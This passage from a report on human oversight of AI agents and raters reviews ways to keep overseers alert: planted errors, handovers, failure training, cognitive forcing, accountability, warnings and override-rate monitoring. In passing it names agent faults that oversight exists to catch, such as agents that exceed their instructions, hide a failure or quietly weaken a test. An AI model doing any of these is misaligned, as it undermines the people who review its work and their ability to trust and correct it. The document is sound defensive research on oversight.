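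A replacement may also have used the model heavily, since someone who has never overseen it at work may use it at home every evening. Employers could ask new overseers how much they have used the model, much as the NRC requires resident inspectors to disclose existing relationships with plant staff (*Resident Inspector Program*, 2022). If everyone at a company uses the same model, the company may be unable to find a replacement without long exposure to it, and outside reviewers would be more useful.

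A handover could also reveal whether the old overseer had drifted. The NRC typically allows a new resident inspector to overlap with the old one for about three months. During a similar overlap, both overseers could judge the same outputs separately before discussing them. If the newcomer objected more often, a third person would have to check who was right, because the newcomer might be noticing faults the old overseer had learned to ignore, or might not know the system yet. Once the two began discussing cases, the newcomer could pick up the old overseer's leniency along with their knowledge.

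## Do planted errors, feedback and training keep trust accurate?

An employer who keeps the same overseers in the job can still try to stop their trust in a model from drifting. It can test them regularly, let them experience the model's failures, change what they must do on screen, or hold them accountable for what they approve. Most of the evidence comes from baggage screeners, students and people role-playing office jobs, and very little comes from people who oversee language models.

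### Testing overseers with planted errors

A planted error is a fault that someone inserts into the work to test whether the overseer catches it. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a fake, and if so the screener checks the image again with the fake removed. EU rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few fakes, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

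In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these fakes, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They tested how many fakes a screener must see before the score reflects ability more than luck. In the first two and a half years, about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores came from real differences between them. That is good enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 fakes, depending on the half-year.

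The number rose over time because screeners were catching more of the fakes, so good screeners stood out less. The screeners may have become better at the job, or they may only have learned to recognise the fakes, since the airport replaced only about a tenth or more of its fake pictures each year.

The scores help predict how well screeners detect real threats. The researchers compared them with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the auditors' items, a smaller share than they caught of the fakes. One reason may be that many fakes look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of fakes for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray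 Baggage Screening?*, and 34% showed visible artefacts or an unrealistic scenario. An employer who plants clumsy faults in an AI agent's work would similarly overestimate how well overseers catch real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output, and suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break, rotated or retrained. But a single miss is weak evidence, because someone who catches 80% of planted errors has a 67% chance of missing at least one of the next five.

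### How many planted errors does it take?

To find out whether an overseer has got worse, an employer has to compare the hit rate in two periods. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of planted errors needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 7.85 gives the comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of finding a change when there is none. The table assumes one prompt in 50 contains a planted error.

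| Change in hit rate | Planted errors per period | Prompts per period |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 20% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 17% to 5% | 103 | 5,150 |
| 85% to 80% | 903 | 45,150 |

The middle row shows the decline that Anthropic found over a session in its permission-prompt study. A programmer who answers 100 prompts a day would take more than ten working weeks to answer 5,150, and the second period would take just as long. The employer couldn't be confident that the programmer had got worse until months after the change.

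Pooling the test across a team makes it much faster. If 20 overseers share the 103 planted errors, each sees about five, which takes less than three days at the same pace. The result shows whether the team's average has fallen, but not who is responsible. That is enough to decide whether the team's working conditions need to change, and it avoids punishing people for bad luck.

Planted errors measure only the hit rate, so an employer also needs the false-alarm rate. The airport's software couldn't measure this, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. Measuring it should be easier with coding agents. If nearly all ordinary commands are harmless, the share of them that the overseer rejects is a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate.

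Planting errors requires someone to write realistic faults and keep replacing them, and the system must never run a planted command, even if the overseer approves it. The feedback can also mislead overseers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake. An overseer might likewise flag a suspicious command, learn that nobody planted it, and let it through.

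### Do planted errors also make people more alert?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so adding fake ones might improve detection as well as measure it. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

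*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments that spread the extra targets through the work, as airports do. In the first, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays improved detection on the ordinary ones about as much as a burst did. In a later experiment, the hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%. False alarms barely changed, but they were so rare that a small shift in people's willingness to report a target would have been hard to see.

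The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes first, without making them inspect more of the display. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because nobody can plant a fault that nobody has thought of. Even with known faults, a company that plants dangerous shell commands may get overseers who are good at noticing them but still miss an agent that quietly weakens a test.

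A final experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback isn't essential. Feedback may do harm when faults are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to recognise one didn't clearly change. The increase in reluctance was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9).

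This is probably because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The finding comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways, and small studies tended to report larger shifts. Still, it is a reason not to tell overseers after each approval that the command was fine. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments on advice, feedback made people much less willing to follow a model that had been consistently wrong. Feedback seems most useful when there are enough errors for it to reveal, which is another reason to plant some.

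The time and money spent on planted errors could also go to other checks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a screening task didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. The known cases may still have helped, since a second screener is a strong check to be compared against. But an employer with few overseers and very risky work might do better to have two people review the same output, provided they don't tend to miss the same errors.

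### Training with failures

Overseers can also see a system fail before they start relying on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people running a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check its diagnoses by looking up readings. During training, some participants saw the aid misdiagnose faults, while the others only learned that it could.

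Those who had experienced failures later looked up more of the information they needed to verify the aid, but still didn't check everything. The researchers concluded that the training might not completely stop people from following wrong advice.

The experiment was small and can't show whether the benefit would last through months of good performance. It might not, since in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment any extra alertness after a visible failure may have faded after a single correct task. If the benefit does fade, training with failures would have to be repeated. It would then closely resemble a programme of planted errors, except that the overseer would know when it was happening.

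Training the overseers of coding agents this way would be cheap. A company could collect real cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions or hid a failure, mix them with sound outputs, and have new overseers work through the whole set. The sound outputs are important because people who see only failures might just learn to object more often.

### Changing what the screen asks for

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such designs with ordinary AI explanations. They asked 199 participants to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

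Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people only the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than those who don't, so the overseers who most need these designs may benefit least from them.

The participants disliked the steps, so a company that adds them to its coding agent may lose customers to one that doesn't. Users can also often switch off whatever annoys them, as many Claude Code users have done with permission prompts. A laboratory has more control over its own staff and could make the steps compulsory for a few important decisions, where the delay matters least.

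Mitchell and colleagues favour having overseers record their own view before seeing the model's, because this prevents the model's answer from anchoring theirs and leaves a record for later analysis. If overseers' first judgements stay independent but their final ones increasingly match the model's, they are deferring more. If even their first judgements move towards the model's, their own standards may have changed. The method suits raters, who can score an answer before seeing a second model's critique. It works less well for permission prompts, because overseers can't judge a command before seeing it, though they could write down beforehand what they expect the agent to change.

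Explaining a recommendation may not make people check it. In an experiment with 90 people solving traffic-route problems, *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) found that people behaved more complacently when the system gave reasons for its advice. Displaying the model's confidence is not a safe remedy either. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, only quoted evidence without a verdict clearly improved raters' overall accuracy.

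A more unusual idea is to stop asking people whether anything is wrong. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment in which people chose the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. People usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but in this experiment they didn't, and they often picked the target when there was one. The effect of rarity returned in another study when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked really was a target.

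An employer could adapt this by showing a reviewer 20 commands and asking which is the most suspicious. Someone else, or a more thorough test, would then have to decide whether that command was dangerous, since the same reviewer would probably dismiss it. Most of the selected commands would be harmless, so the extra checking would be worthwhile only for work where a miss could do serious harm.

### Holding people accountable

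People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a flight simulation with an automated aid. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who weren't. This is encouraging because most other remedies Skitka tested achieved little.

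Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, studied accountability for AI-generated text in six experiments with 1,370 people. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contradicted the shop's instructions. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on every order. Some participants read that they had to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others read that a basic check was enough and no manager would look.

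People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who reported more were more likely to accept the two wrong posts. The same pattern appeared among 160 retail workers. Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the main cause of complacency about AI output.

The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The analysis used participants' ratings of how accountable they felt, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. Once the researchers controlled for complacency, feeling accountable had no clear link with whether people accepted the wrong text. For the post about free shipping, the estimate was that people who felt more accountable accepted the wrong text more often, though this could easily be due to chance. So the experiments show that people who feel more accountable say they are more careful, but leave some doubt about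 whether accountability changes what they approve.

In a later experiment about customer refunds, accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the procedure was complicated and participants imagined having several other urgent jobs. In another experiment, people who reported more complacency were less willing to check an AI's work, but only if they thought they were part of a closely connected team. They may have assumed that a colleague would catch any mistake, which is a risk for any system with several layers of review.

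Le and Kunz also found that when participants expected their employer to judge them on whether they followed the correct procedure, the more complacent ones were more inclined to use a faulty letter. When participants expected it to judge their results, that link disappeared. Judging overseers by results is difficult, though, because serious faults are so rare that an overseer could approve everything for years and have an excellent record. Planted errors would help by supplying results often enough to judge people on. The employer would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because overseers judged only on their misses could protect themselves by objecting to everything.

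Simply watching people may have a more limited effect. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* tested whether filming people would make them miss fewer rare targets. According to a summary in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people found more targets overall when filmed, but rarity reduced their detection as much as it did without the camera.

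### Are warnings enough?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. As adopted in 2024, the Act was due to apply this requirement from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

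Article 14 requires more than a warning. Overseers must also be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stop it. But the article would rarely cover a programmer using a coding agent or a red-teamer at an AI company. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) write that the Act assumes oversight is effective without giving evidence, and that it leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight requires.

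An overseer can know about automation bias and still be affected by it. In the spacecraft experiment, people who had only learned that the aid could fail checked it less than people who had seen it fail. The word "Verify" beside each recommendation didn't help Skitka's students, and a banner about sycophancy didn't measurably reduce the influence of sycophancy on people's views of their own conflicts.

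More specific instruction has worked somewhat better, at least in reducing how often people followed wrong recommendations in Skitka's experiment. Le and Kunz also cite a 2019 study by Banker and Khetani, in which educating people about algorithms made them less likely to follow inferior product recommendations. A company that wants to meet the substance of Article 14 should teach overseers which faults to expect and how to test for them. It should also measure whether they catch more faults afterwards, since asking whether they feel more aware would reveal very little.

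### Monitoring the overseers

Companies already record how long reviews take and how often people override the model. Mitchell and colleagues propose using such records to detect fading attention. Warning signs would include reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews taking no longer when the agent's actions become more complicated, and reviewers disagreeing less often. They also suggest tracking whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, an idea they present as new.

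These records cost almost nothing to collect, but they are hard to interpret. The override rate depends on the model as well as the overseer:

override rate = (share of faulty outputs × hit rate) + (share of sound outputs × false-alarm rate)

Suppose an overseer wrongly rejects 2% of sound outputs throughout. The table shows two ways the override rate could fall from 7.8% to 4.9%.

| | Faulty outputs | Hit rate | Override rate | Faults approved per 1,000 outputs |
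|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 60% | 7.8% | 40 |
| The model improves | 5% | 60% | 4.9% | 20 |
| The overseer checks less | 10% | 31% | 4.9% | 69 |

The number of faults that get through halves if the model has improved and rises by almost three quarters if the overseer has started checking less, but a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell which has happened. Planted errors make it possible to tell, because the employer knows how many there are. The overseer would still catch about 60% of them in the first case, but only about 31% in the second. By the earlier formula, about 43 planted errors in each period should be enough to detect the difference.

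Review time is ambiguous too. A reviewer may get faster because they have learned where faults usually are, and a long review may include a break. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help them find rare targets, so a minimum review time might only cause delay.

When a manager rewards a measure, people also have a reason to improve the measure instead of the work. Overseers who know their employer tracks overrides can reject a few harmless commands each day to look alert. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and warn that monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could later use the data to assess staff. It would be fairer, and probably more informative, to use review times and override rates only to decide when a team needs a test with planted errors.

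### The practices compared

The ratings in the table are judgements of how well each practice addresses the stated problem. "Overseeing language models" includes paid raters and people testing a coding agent.

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Strength of evidence | Tested on people overseeing language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, to measure detection | Nobody knows the overseer's hit rate | Strong in baggage screening, for the kinds of fault planted | Yes, once per tester in Anthropic's permission-prompt study |
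| Planted errors or bursts of frequent faults, to raise detection | People miss rare faults | Moderate, mostly from laboratory searches | No |
| Feedback after every decision | Trust doesn't follow the model's record | Mixed: helps when errors are common, may backfire when they are rare | Partly, with people taking a model's advice |
| Training with failures | Too little checking | Limited: more checking, but some wrong advice still gets through | No |
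| Judging first, waiting, or help on request | Accepting the model's answer without thinking | Moderate, but users dislike it | No |
| Evidence without a verdict | Copying the model's verdict | Moderate, though the benefit disappeared in a later round | Yes, with paid raters |
| Accountability | Too little effort | Moderate for simulated flying, weak for AI-written text | Only in role-play |
| General warnings | Unawareness of automation bias | Weak, and several tests found no clear benefit | Only with ordinary users |
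| Tracking review time and overrides | Fading attention goes unnoticed | Weak on its own, because a better model looks the same | Recorded, but not checked against known faults |
| Session limits | Tiredness | Weak for detection, better for comfort | No |
| Rotation | Familiarity and misplaced trust | Moderate for human inspectors, with a loss of expertise | No |
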